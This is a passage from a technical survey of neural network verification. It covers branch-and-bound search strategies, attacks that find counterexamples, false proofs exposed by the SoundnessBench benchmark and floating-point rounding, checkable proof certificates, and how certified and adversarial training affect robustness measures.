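| NeuralSAT | – | 343 |
| ABONN | 397 | – |
| Oliva, greedy | – | 539 |
| Oliva, annealing | – | 510 |

The improvements came from the CIFAR-10 networks. On the smaller MNIST network, for instance, ABONN solved 92 queries and the baseline 95.

Zhang and colleagues report speedups of up to 80× over the baseline, with a median of 2.2×. On the two MNIST networks, the greedy version's median speedups were only 1.04× and 1.10×, and on one MNIST query it took about 50 times as long as the baseline. An unlucky search order could cause such a slowdown on a SAT query, but the order alone should not cause one on an UNSAT query.

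The results by verdict are largely consistent with this. Oliva was faster than the baseline on SAT queries for all five networks, and its greedy version had a median speedup of about 2.5× on one CIFAR-10 network and about 3× on another. On UNSAT queries it took about as long as the baseline.

ABONN also found counterexamples faster on both networks for which Fukuda and colleagues break down the results. Its proofs took the same time as the baseline's on the MNIST network but less time on the CIFAR-10 network. Exploring the subdomains in a different order cannot by itself explain that speedup. Fukuda and colleagues suspect that their search led the splitting rule to choose better ReLUs. If so, the choice of ReLU depended on more than the subdomain, and the two methods built different trees.

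Another advantage of the annealing version is that a failed run can be repeated with different random choices. On 34 SAT queries, repeated runs found several counterexamples that ABONN missed. However, this comparison favors Oliva, because several runs use several times as much computation as one.

### Skipping bounds along a path

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, try to speed up the proofs instead. Along any path down the tree, the bound usually rises until it passes 0, and ordinary branch and bound computes it after every split. Their method, BMiner, makes several splits at once without computing the bounds in between.

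Suppose the bound first rises above 0 after 20 splits. Computing every bound from 0 splits to 20 takes 21 calculations. The simpler version of BMiner computes the bound after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 splits, which places the first positive bound between 16 and 32. It then tries 24, 20, 18 and 19, for a total of 11 calculations. The verifier still has to deal with the other half of every split along the path, so the proof covers the whole region.

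A second version extrapolates. If the bound is −2 before any split and −1.5 after five, it has risen by 0.1 per split and should reach 0 after 20, so BMiner tries 20 next. On long paths in one proof, this version needed an average of 6.3 bounds per path, compared with 11.2 for the simpler version.

BMiner relies on the bound rising along the path, which is not guaranteed in α,β-CROWN because the slopes change from one subdomain to the next. Ren and colleagues checked how often the bound falls in α,β-CROWN's search trees. On four of the five networks, more than 97% of the paths had no fall in the bound, but on the larger MNIST network only 72% had none. A fall in the bound can waste time, but it does not make the proof unsound.

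The extrapolating version took 17% to 29% less time than α,β-CROWN on average, depending on the network. In the worst case it took 16.7% more, because it had jumped too far and had to go back. It also changes which ReLUs get split, because it takes the k best candidates from one ranking, whereas the usual rule ranks them again after every split.

Ren and colleagues also ran Oliva, so their results are useful for comparing a search for counterexamples with searches for proofs. The totals cover 500 queries, 100 for each network.

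| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 |
| BMiner, simpler version | 366 | 8 |
| BMiner, with extrapolation | 373 | 12 |

Oliva found 37 more counterexamples than α,β-CROWN and 80 fewer proofs, but its search order is probably not the reason it found fewer proofs. According to Zhang and colleagues, Oliva gets its bounds from linear programs, which are slower than β-CROWN's bounds, so it would probably have found fewer proofs in any order. Measuring the trade-off properly requires running the same verifier with two different orders. The level-by-level comparison did this, and the proofs took about the same time in both.

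### Was α,β-CROWN running at full strength?

The ABONN and Oliva papers measure speedups against the level-by-level baseline. Both also compare the number of queries solved with α,β-CROWN's, but these comparisons probably understate what the complete tool can do.

The hardware is one reason to be cautious about these comparisons with α,β-CROWN. All three papers, including the one on BMiner, report using eight CPU cores and mention no GPU, although α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from one. On the larger MNIST network in the Oliva study, α,β-CROWN solved 44 of 78 queries, while the plain baseline solved 65. The ABONN study has a similar result, with 43 solved by α,β-CROWN and 59 by the baseline. It would be surprising if α,β-CROWN, which has won several competitions, lost to plain branch and bound when run in its usual configuration.

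It is also unclear whether α,β-CROWN's attacks were on. Zhang and colleagues ran it with its "default branch-and-bound settings" and mention an initial random attack only for NeuralSAT. In the BMiner study, α,β-CROWN found seven counterexamples on queries where Oliva found 44. A normal PGD attack finds most counterexamples for typical image classifiers, so seven seems low if the attacks were on. But the queries may have been hard to attack. In the Oliva study, Zhang and colleagues adjusted each tolerance until the baseline needed at least one split, which removes queries where the first candidate point is a counterexample.

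In the Oliva study, the greedy version solved 271 queries that the baseline did not. If its proofs took about as long as the baseline's, most of those 271 should be SAT. But in the BMiner study, which used networks with the same names, only 44 of the 328 queries that Oliva solved were SAT. The two sets of queries may differ a great deal, but the Oliva study's breakdown by verdict deserves some caution until somebody repeats it.

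Guo and colleagues used MIPVerify, Neurify, DeepZ and DeepPoly in their experiments on eager falsification, and did not compare it with α,β-CROWN. So there is good evidence that ordering helps plain branch and bound on a CPU, but we don't yet know whether it would help α,β-CROWN much on a GPU after PGD has removed the easy SAT queries.

### Searching over activation patterns

BaB-Attack uses branch and bound purely as an attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, 2022) point out that gradient attacks search the input space and can miss counterexamples because f is not convex. BaB-Attack instead searches over activation patterns, the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Since f is linear for each pattern, the flat stretches that stop PGD on the example network don't stop BaB-Attack, just as they don't stop a mixed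 integer solver.

Croce and Hein (2018) had already searched the linear pieces directly in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, optimizing over them to find the smallest input change that alters a classification. They improved on the Carlini–Wagner attack in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%, and describe it as the best attack available at the time.

When a network is too large for a mixed integer solver, BaB-Attack uses bounds computed on a GPU to decide which activation patterns to pursue. Its beam search keeps a limited number of promising subdomains at each level of the tree and drops the others. With 100 subdomains per level, 20 levels take at most about 4,000 bounds, whereas the full tree has about two million nodes. BaB-Attack also collects points from attacks that take little compute and uses the activation patterns of those points to guide the search.

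BaB-Attack searches quickly because it drops subdomains without proving them safe. For the same reason, it can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist, even though it uses the same bounds as a proof. Running it therefore leaves less time for proving, while changing only the order in which branch and bound explores subdomains still makes progress toward a proof.

In a presentation of the method, Zhang describes tests on hard queries. No verifier could prove them, and neither PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts nor AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, could find a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues report that BaB-Attack succeeded on some queries where input-space attacks had failed, and that it was faster and more successful than attacks based on a mixed integer solver. This is a much stronger comparison than one with plain branch and bound. But the queries were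 selected because PGD had failed on them, so the results show that BaB-Attack can supplement PGD and provide little evidence about which is better on ordinary queries.

Marabou can use another local search over activation patterns, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022. It starts from a relaxed solution that violates the property and measures how far each ReLU's output is from the correct value. If a ReLU has input z and the relaxation gives it output y, its error is y − ReLU(z), which equals the smaller of y and y − z. The total error is called the sum of infeasibilities, and if it is zero, the relaxed solution is a real counterexample.

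The sum is hard to minimize directly because each ReLU involves a choice between y and y − z. The search fixes these choices by guessing an activation pattern, solves the resulting linear program, and then changes the guess for one ReLU at a time. In the example network with δ = 0.09, guessing that all three ReLUs are inactive gives a smallest possible sum of 0.09. Changing only the first guess lowers it to 0, which gives a counterexample with x between 0.49 and 0.5. Changing only the second raises it to 0.1, and changing only the third raises it to 0.2.

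In a larger network, every single change may raise the sum even though a counterexample exists, so the search sometimes accepts a worse pattern at random. On an UNSAT query the sum cannot reach zero, and the solver has to return to splitting for the proof.

### How long should an attack run?

An example with invented figures illustrates the trade-off between finding counterexamples and completing proofs. Of 1,000 queries with a limit of 100 seconds each, 300 are SAT and 700 are UNSAT. An attack runs in five-second rounds, and each round finds a counterexample for half of the SAT queries that are still open. Each round also leaves too little time to prove seven (1%) of the UNSAT queries.

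| Round | Counterexamples gained | Proofs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 7 |
| 2 | 75 | 7 |
| 3 | about 38 | 7 |
| 4 | about 19 | 7 |
| 5 | about 9 | 7 |
| 6 | about 5 | 7 |

The attack should stop after five rounds (25 seconds). By then it has found about 291 counterexamples, but 35 proofs have been lost. A sixth round would lose more answers than it gained.

In general, let p be the current probability that the query is SAT, s the chance that the next round finds a counterexample if there is one, and c the share of proofs that the round would cost. Another round is worthwhile as long as

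p · s > (1 − p) · c.

With s = 0.5 and c = 0.01, the limit is p = 2%. Each failed round lowers p, from 30% at the start to 1.3% after the fifth. If only 50 of the 1,000 queries were SAT, the attack should stop after two rounds.

The assumption that every round succeeds half the time is optimistic. Suppose the attack can never find the counterexamples for 60 of the 300 SAT queries. The best stopping point is still five rounds, but about 68 SAT queries remain after them, and p is almost 9%. A sixth round of the same attack would find only about four of them. It would make more sense to try another method, such as BaB-Attack, or to let branch and bound narrow the region first.

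The loss c depends on how many proofs finish just before the limit. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with a one-hour limit, β-CROWN averaged less than two minutes per query, so another minute of attack would probably have lost very few proofs. In a competition with a 20-second limit, a few seconds could matter much more. The calculation also changes for a user who cares about total running time, because 25 seconds of attack on each of the 700 UNSAT queries adds almost five hours, even though only 35 of them lose their proof.

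In their 2023 experiments, De Palma and colleagues used a rough version of such a stopping rule. They ran 40 steps of PGD before branch and bound, and ended later attacks early if success seemed unlikely. The rule they used in 2022 ended the whole verification if a timeout seemed likely. This frees time for other queries, but it can abandon a proof that would have finished just before the limit.

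## Can a verdict of UNSAT be trusted if counterexamples are hard to find?

An UNSAT verdict is only as reliable as the program that computed it. In theory, a lower bound above 0 rules out every counterexample, but a programming or rounding error can make the computed bound too high. The usual way to expose such a false proof is to find a counterexample, so false proofs are harder to detect when counterexamples are hard to find.

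### How a false proof escapes notice

There is no quick test for a false UNSAT verdict, so the VNN-COMP organizers accept every UNSAT verdict unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

In 2023, this rule failed on a benchmark of vision transformers. Marabou reported a proof for every query, and no participant found a counterexample to any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these proofs later turned out unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

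The scoring system deters false proofs only if other tools can refute them. An accepted answer earns 10 points and a refuted one loses 150, so wrong UNSAT verdicts gain points on average if competitors refute fewer than one in 16 of them. A false proof would almost certainly lose points on easily attacked sentence classifiers, but it could well escape the penalty on networks that are hard to attack.

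### Training a network to hide a counterexample

Zhou and colleagues got around the problem by building networks with counterexamples that they already knew. Several of them also work on α,β-CROWN. They constructed each network in four steps:

1. They drew 20 random inputs, gave each one of two labels at random, and placed a box around it that extended 0.2 or 0.5 in every direction.
2. In ten of the boxes, they planted a counterexample near a corner, with every coordinate at least 98% of the way to its limit.
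3. They trained the network to misclassify the planted points and to classify everything else in the boxes correctly.
4. They discarded any planted counterexample that an attack could find. The attacks were AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each.

The two training goals conflict because the network has to change its prediction within a very small distance of the planted point. Zhou and colleagues used two techniques to handle this. First, they required the wrong label to win by a margin of only 0.01, since a larger margin made the counterexample easier for attacks to find. Second, they trained on the attack points from up to 300 recent rounds at once, because a network trained on only the latest points tended to become vulnerable again to earlier ones.

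Both techniques were needed to hide most of the counterexamples. In tests on four settings of a small convolutional network, training on only the latest attack points produced no hidden counterexamples. Without the small margin, an average of at most 1.2 out of 10 stayed hidden, compared with about six to ten with both techniques.

The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, plus 260 queries without one. The queries without planted counterexamples prevent developers from assuming that every answer is SAT. On two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues measured how far the planted counterexamples were from the nearest correctly classified input. On average, a change of 0.00026 per coordinate on one network and 0.00073 on the other was enough to restore the correct label.

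### The false proofs it exposed

Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou with a limit of 100 seconds per query. The table gives the number of false proofs on the five networks where any occurred. For α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the first number is for ReLU splits and the second for input splits.

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
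|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. An average-pooling layer slides a window across its input and outputs the mean of the values at each position. The auto_LiRPA library computed bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width, so that neighboring positions never overlapped. In the benchmark's networks the window moved by a different distance, and the library returned invalid bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the error.

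Both verifiers use auto_LiRPA, so their agreement would have seemed to confirm the false proofs. Agreement between tools is much stronger evidence if they compute their bounds with separate code.

The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown. Its developers suspect the interaction with the quadratic programming part of Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs. But on the average-pooling networks, they also proved none of the ordinary queries, so the lack of false proofs there is weak evidence that they handled average pooling correctly.

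α,β-CROWN proved 70% to 75% of those ordinary queries, depending on how it split them, and Zhou and colleagues regard these proofs as probably unsound too. Some of the properties may still be true. An invalid proof can lead to a correct verdict, and no counterexample could ever expose the error in that case.

### Errors that the benchmark can miss

Zhou and colleagues also tested how large an error has to be before the benchmark reveals it. They deliberately introduced errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran both tools with input splits on four convolutional networks.

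One test used verifiers modified to shrink the input region and the intermediate bounds. The first false proof appeared only when these were shrunk by 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the tool. The planted counterexamples lie in the outermost 2% of the region, so shrinking it by just over 2% already excludes them. The modified verifiers therefore probably missed the counterexamples at much smaller reductions, but still couldn't finish a proof within 100 seconds.

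In another test, the verifiers threw away a random share of new subdomains without checking them. The first false proof appeared when that share reached 38% to 45%. A rough calculation explains why the threshold is so high. Each split creates two subdomains, so if the verifier throws away 40% of them, an average of 1.2 remain. Unless the bounds also rule out some of these, the list keeps growing and the query times out.

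A verifier could therefore lose a tenth of its subdomains and still pass this test. On easier queries, where the bounds quickly rule out almost all of the input region except the part with the counterexample, the same error could produce a false proof.

### The 2026 soundness benchmark

The α,β-CROWN team proposed a new version for VNN-COMP 2026, with 60 queries on a simple feedforward network and a residual network. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

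| Tool | SAT | UNSAT | Penalties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 | 100.0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 | 83.0 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 | 39.6 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 | 26.4 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 | 26.4 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 | 20.8 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN solved six more queries than Vibecheck but lost first place on its own team's benchmark because of one penalty. This was its only penalty in the regular track.

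The organizers count incorrect results and missing counterexamples together as penalties, so a penalty does not necessarily mean a false proof. α,β-CROWN may have returned UNSAT for a query that another tool refuted, or SAT without a valid counterexample, and the totals don't show which. The same is true of NeuralSAT's eight penalties.

The penalty count can be misleading. Agate, an early-stage verifier by David Shriver, received 955 penalties, about five times as many as all the other tools together. Shriver says that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples made Agate's counterexamples invalid. On the sentence classifiers, Agate received 661 penalties, and other tools found 662 counterexamples. Most of Agate's SAT verdicts were therefore probably correct, even though the counterexamples it gave for them were invalid.

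The 14 UNSAT verdicts look fairly reliable. Five tools each received credit for 14, and they include PyRAT and CORA, which compute their bounds differently from auto_LiRPA. If these are the same 14 queries, the other 46 are probably all SAT, which matches α,β-CROWN's 45 counterexamples and one penalty. The 2025 answers were easier to judge because Kaulen and colleagues describe that year's soundness benchmark as containing only SAT queries. The 2026 description no longer includes this statement.

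The sat_relu benchmark also has known answers, because its author knew which of the logic formulas could be satisfied. In practice, counterexamples are easy to find for all 50 satisfiable formulas, so a false proof on any of them would be exposed. But the networks have only one hidden layer of ReLUs, so the benchmark would not reveal errors in how a verifier handles average pooling or attention layers. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers like these as the ground truth in future competitions.

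### What counts as a valid counterexample

A counterexample can settle a dispute about an UNSAT verdict only if it is checked reliably. Earlier competitions accepted points that violated the specification's limits by up to a small tolerance, so an UNSAT verdict and a counterexample to it could both count as correct.

If x ranges from 0 to 0.48995 in the example network with δ = 0.09, then f(x) = 0.49 − x near the upper end, so the minimum is 0.00005 and the correct answer is UNSAT. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, another tool could submit x = 0.49005, where f is −0.00005. This point violates the property but lies outside the input region.

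The stricter 2026 check prevents this because it allows no tolerance on the input. It still allows a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output. A counterexample that needs this tolerance earns full points but cannot refute another tool's UNSAT verdict.

This rule prevents near misses from invalidating correct proofs, but it can also let a false proof stand. If the only counterexamples are so close to the limit that rounding changes the result, the organizers may be unable to confirm them. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also uses rounded arithmetic, so it cannot settle such cases.

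### Proofs that nobody disputes

The 2023 transformer benchmark appeared again in 2026, with 200 queries. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, received credit for proving all 200. α,β-CROWN proved 123, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70, and no tool reported a counterexample.

Up to 77 of ACT's proofs therefore have no confirmation from another tool. This does not suggest that they are wrong, since ACT may have a better method for these networks. Most of the remaining properties may well be true, because the α,β-CROWN team had removed queries on which a strong PGD attack succeeded. But this filtering also makes a false proof hard to expose, and the team warns that the benchmark may not reveal soundness problems.

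ACT's developers use another check that does not need a counterexample. They run the network on sample inputs and test whether each neuron's value lies within its computed bounds. Suppose a faulty verifier claims that ReLU(x − 0.4) is at most 0.5 for x between 0 and 1. Running the example network at x = 1 gives 0.6 for this ReLU, which exposes the error even though f(1) is positive and the property may hold. A sampled input can miss a small error in the bounds, but each input tests the bounds of many neurons.

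### False proofs from rounding

Even a correctly programmed verifier can give a false proof if it ignores rounding. Computers usually store each number in a neural network in 32 or 64 bits and round the result of each operation. A 32-bit number has about seven significant decimal digits.

An artificial network shows how this can go wrong:

f(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216), with x from 0 to 1.

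In exact arithmetic, the large constants cancel and f(x) = 0.5 − x, so x = 1 is a counterexample with f(1) = −0.5. But just above 16,777,216, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart, so adding any x from 0 to 1 to 16,777,216 rounds to 16,777,216, and subtracting the constant leaves 0. A verifier that uses 32-bit arithmetic and ignores rounding gets a lower bound of 0.5 and returns UNSAT.

An attack in 32-bit arithmetic would not expose the error, because the network's computed output is 0.5 at every point tested. A 64-bit run at x = 1 gives −0.5. The property therefore holds for the 32-bit program but fails for the 64-bit program and for the mathematical function. It must be clear which of these a proof covers.

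Constants this large are unusual, and the errors in ordinary networks are much smaller. These errors matter most when the computed bound is barely above 0. A bound of 0.05 will usually still be positive after accounting for them, but a bound of 0.0000001 may not be. α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, and using 64-bit reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

A verifier can remove this risk for the mathematical function by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the example, the limits of x + 16,777,216 would then be 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The inner difference could be as large as 2, and the lower bound on f would be −1.5. This bound is loose but valid, so it prevents the false proof. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic, though in 2026 they limit the claim to runs on a CPU.

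### Proofs that another program can check

The most direct remedy is for the verifier to supply a proof that a simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes such a method for Marabou. The verifier records its splits as a tree and adds a certificate for the subdomain at each leaf. The certificate shows that assuming a counterexample there leads to a contradiction.

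The example network with δ = 0.15 has a simple certificate for x between 0.4 and 0.5, where f(x) = 0.55 − x. A counterexample would have to satisfy two inequalities:

0.55 − x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 0.5.

Adding the two inequalities gives 0.55 ≤ 0.5, which is false, so no counterexample exists in this subdomain. The certificate consists of the two multipliers, both equal to 1. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

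The checker goes through the tree, confirms that the splits cover the whole region, and adds up the inequalities for each subdomain. It doesn't need to search for the multipliers or decide which ReLU to split. If a numerical error led Marabou to a false UNSAT verdict, the check fails on at least one subdomain and the user gets a warning, even if nobody has found a counterexample.

But the user now has to trust the checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. The program avoids division, which makes it more stable, but rounding errors remain possible. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proves that the checking algorithm is correct,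 including its use of the Farkas lemma.

A more reliable checker is usually slower, so *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), which describes an earlier stage of the same work, offers several modes that balance reliability and speed differently.

Proofs can also be very large. β-CROWN with FSB averaged about 208,000 branches on one of the CIFAR-10 networks discussed earlier. About half the nodes in a tree that size are endpoints, and each endpoint needs a certificate, so the proof would need roughly 104,000 of them. If each certificate held 1,000 four-byte numbers, the proof for one query would take about 400 megabytes. Better compression could reduce this, but no known method keeps every UNSAT proof short.

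Ladner and colleagues name mandatory UNSAT proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. The work they cite includes "Generating and checking DNN verification proofs" by Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer. Duong and Nguyen also develop NeuralSAT, so research on these proofs is not limited to Marabou.

α,β-CROWN already computes much of what a certificate would need. Any α between 0 and 1 and any β of at least 0 give a valid bound, so a checker could take the final values for each discarded subdomain and repeat the backward pass once in exact arithmetic, without repeating the gradient ascent. It would also have to check the intermediate bounds and use its own code for the linear limits of each operation. If it took those limits from auto_LiRPA, it would have accepted the false average-pooling proofs as well.

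## What do proofs, counterexamples and timeouts say about a model's robustness?

On a set of test images, proofs give a lower bound on how often a model is robust, and counterexamples give an upper bound. The gap between the bounds comes from timeouts, which are not evidence that the model is robust or that it isn't.

### Two limits on one unknown number

A classifier's standard accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) pair it with certified accuracy, the share of images that a verifier proves safe. This is the same measure as the verified accuracy in the earlier comparison with SDP-FO. Accuracy under attack is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which an attack finds no counterexample.

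A user wants to know the true robust accuracy, the share of images for which no counterexample exists. If the proofs are sound, it lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

Suppose a network labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack finds counterexamples for 150 of those 800. The verifier proves 600 of the other 650 safe and times out on the remaining 50. Certified accuracy is then 60%, accuracy under attack is 65%, and the true robust accuracy lies from 60% to 65%. The 200 misclassified images count against the network on both measures because the unaltered image already violates the property.

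More computing time can only narrow the range. If a longer run proves 20 of the 50 undecided images safe and finds counterexamples for 10, the range becomes 62% to 64%. Leaving out the original 50 undecided images and reporting 600 out of 950, or 63.2%, assumes that they are robust as often as the others, but the verifier failed on them because they were harder than most.

The range applies only to these 1,000 images. A proof covers the region around one photograph, so a new photograph needs a new query. If the 1,000 images are a random sample, a certified accuracy of 60% estimates the certified accuracy on new images with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. This sampling error would remain even if the verifier decided every query.

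Under both measures, robustness is also all or nothing. In the example network with δ = 0.09, the property fails on 2% of the region, and a failure on half the region would count the same.

### What each side measures wrongly

A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. If the attack in the example had found only 90 of the 150 counterexamples, accuracy under attack would have been 71% instead of 65% for the same network. An attack that takes no steps finds no counterexamples, so accuracy under attack equals standard accuracy.

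Loose bounds understate robustness, and the error can be large. Kaulen and colleagues list two results for the same CIFAR-10 network, which allow each color value to change by up to 2/255, or two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Bounds without splitting certified 51.35% of the images, and branch and bound certified 63.24%. The network was the same, so the difference of about 12 points comes from the verifier. For a network trained for a tolerance of 8/255, the same change of verifier raised the certified share by less than one point, from 34.64% to 35.44%.

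A timeout depends on the time limit, the hardware and the verifier's settings as well as on the network. Counting timeouts as failures gives a lower limit on the number of robust images, and counting them as successes gives an upper limit, but neither count shows which of the undecided images are robust.

A short time limit can be enough to rank networks, even if it leaves more individual images undecided. Kaulen and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to compare training methods, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. When they cut the limit to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, the same networks still offered the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy. Total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for one training method and from 1,585 to 227 hours for another. On TinyImageNet, they needed 250 seconds per query to get the same result.

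### Six networks and 60,000 queries

For VNN-COMP 2026, Konstantin Kaulen proposed a benchmark based on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Ladner and colleagues report the standard accuracy, certified accuracy and timeouts. The last column of the table adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy. This sum is an upper bound on true robust accuracy if α,β-CROWN settled all the other queries. CNN-7 is a convolutional network with seven layers.

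| Data and tolerance | Network | Standard | Certified | Undecided | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
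| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out. Almost half of these came from the wide network in the second row. At 1,000 seconds each, the timeouts alone took about 832 hours of running time.

The first two rows show why a higher certified accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a more robust network. The standard CNN-7's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the two networks' ranges overlap. The wide network could be as much as 12.3 points less robust or 8.6 points more robust. The higher certified accuracy means only that α,β-CROWN can prove the standard network robust on more inputs within 1,000 seconds.

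At 8/255 the ranges are much narrower, so we know the robustness of these networks quite precisely. It is also low, since for more than 20% of the test images, the network classifies the original image correctly but misclassifies some altered version within the tolerance.

Kaulen then selected 60 queries for the competition by difficulty. For each network he drew two that α,β-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three on which it had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the 60, found counterexamples for 11 and left 22 undecided.

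The 22 undecided queries make up 37% of the 60, compared with 5% undecided in the full set. The difference comes mainly from the selection, because 18 of the 60 queries had timed out before. At least four of the 22 must be queries that α,β-CROWN had solved in the earlier run. The competition's rules may explain these new timeouts, since they cap a benchmark's time limits at six hours in total, or an average of 360 seconds for 60 queries. A query that once took 900 seconds could easily time out under such a limit, even if the network hasn't changed.

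### Training against attacks and training for proofs

The width of the range depends heavily on how the network was trained. Adversarial training runs an attack on each training image and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error, at the point the attack found. This makes attacks less successful, but the loss depends only on the network's output at that point. The weights can therefore leave many ReLUs unstable and the bounds loose without increasing the loss.

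The pair of cancelling ReLUs from an earlier example, 5·ReLU(x − 0.8) − 5·ReLU(x − 0.8), never changes the output, so removing it would not reduce the adversarial training loss. But for x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives each term a range from 0 to 1 and their difference a range from −1 to 1, so the pair lowers the bound on f by 1.

Certified training computes the loss from such bounds, so it would push the weights of this pair toward zero. The most common version uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which is interval arithmetic applied layer by layer. The resulting networks are easy to verify but usually less accurate on unaltered images. One likely reason is that the training also discourages large, nearly cancelling weights that could have helped the network tell similar images apart.

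Surprisingly, such loose bounds work best for training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to their relative smoothness and continuity, which make the weights easier to optimize. Verification after training still benefits from tighter bounds.

Several methods lie between these two kinds of training. IBP-R, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains on attacks over a region at least 1.6 times as wide as the one to be verified. It also penalizes the area of the triangle that encloses each unstable ReLU. If the ReLU's input ranges from l to u, the area is ½|l|u. A range from −1 to 1 gives an area of 0.5, while an equally wide range from −0.1 to 1.9 gives 0.095. The penalty therefore favors ReLUs that are stable or nearly stable.

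In their 2023 paper, De Palma and colleagues combine the two losses directly. Their method MTL-IBP minimizes

(1 − w) · (loss at the attack point) + w · (loss computed from IBP bounds),

where w is a number from 0 to 1. With w = 0 this is adversarial training, and with w = 1 it is pure IBP training. They call a loss "expressive" if one parameter can move it continuously between these two ends. A related method, CC-IBP, averages the network's score differences first and then computes the loss.

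For example, suppose there are two labels and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct label's score minus the other one's. If m is 1 at the attack point and the IBP bound on m is −2, the two losses are 0.31 and 2.13. With w = 0.1, MTL-IBP takes the weighted average of the losses, which is 0.49. CC-IBP takes the weighted average of the score differences, which is 0.7 and gives a loss of 0.40.

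The true worst-case loss lies between the two ends, but De Palma and colleagues found that choosing w to match it more closely did not necessarily give a better combination of accuracy and verified robustness. The best w also depends on the verifier, since a more precise one can verify a network with looser IBP bounds.

### What the trade-off costs in 2026

De Palma compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10 with a tolerance of 2/255. He measured accuracy under attack with AutoAttack and certified accuracy with the OVAL verifier, using bounds based on α,β-CROWN and at most 600 seconds per image. His own method, CC-Dist, adds a term to CC-IBP that draws the values in the network's last hidden layer toward those of an adversarially trained network.

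| Training | Standard | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% (first 500 images) |
| IBP-R | 79.55% | 67.53% | 60.84% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 68.71% | 63.21% |
| CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |

The adversarially trained network withstood attacks best of the five, but the verifier could prove only six of its first 500 images safe, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 1% to about 73%. The attack result may well be close to the true figure, as it is for CC-IBP at 8/255, where 36.06% of images survived the attack and 34.89% were provably safe. But attacks may also miss more counterexamples on a network trained against them, and earlier defenses that looked strong have failed against better attacks.

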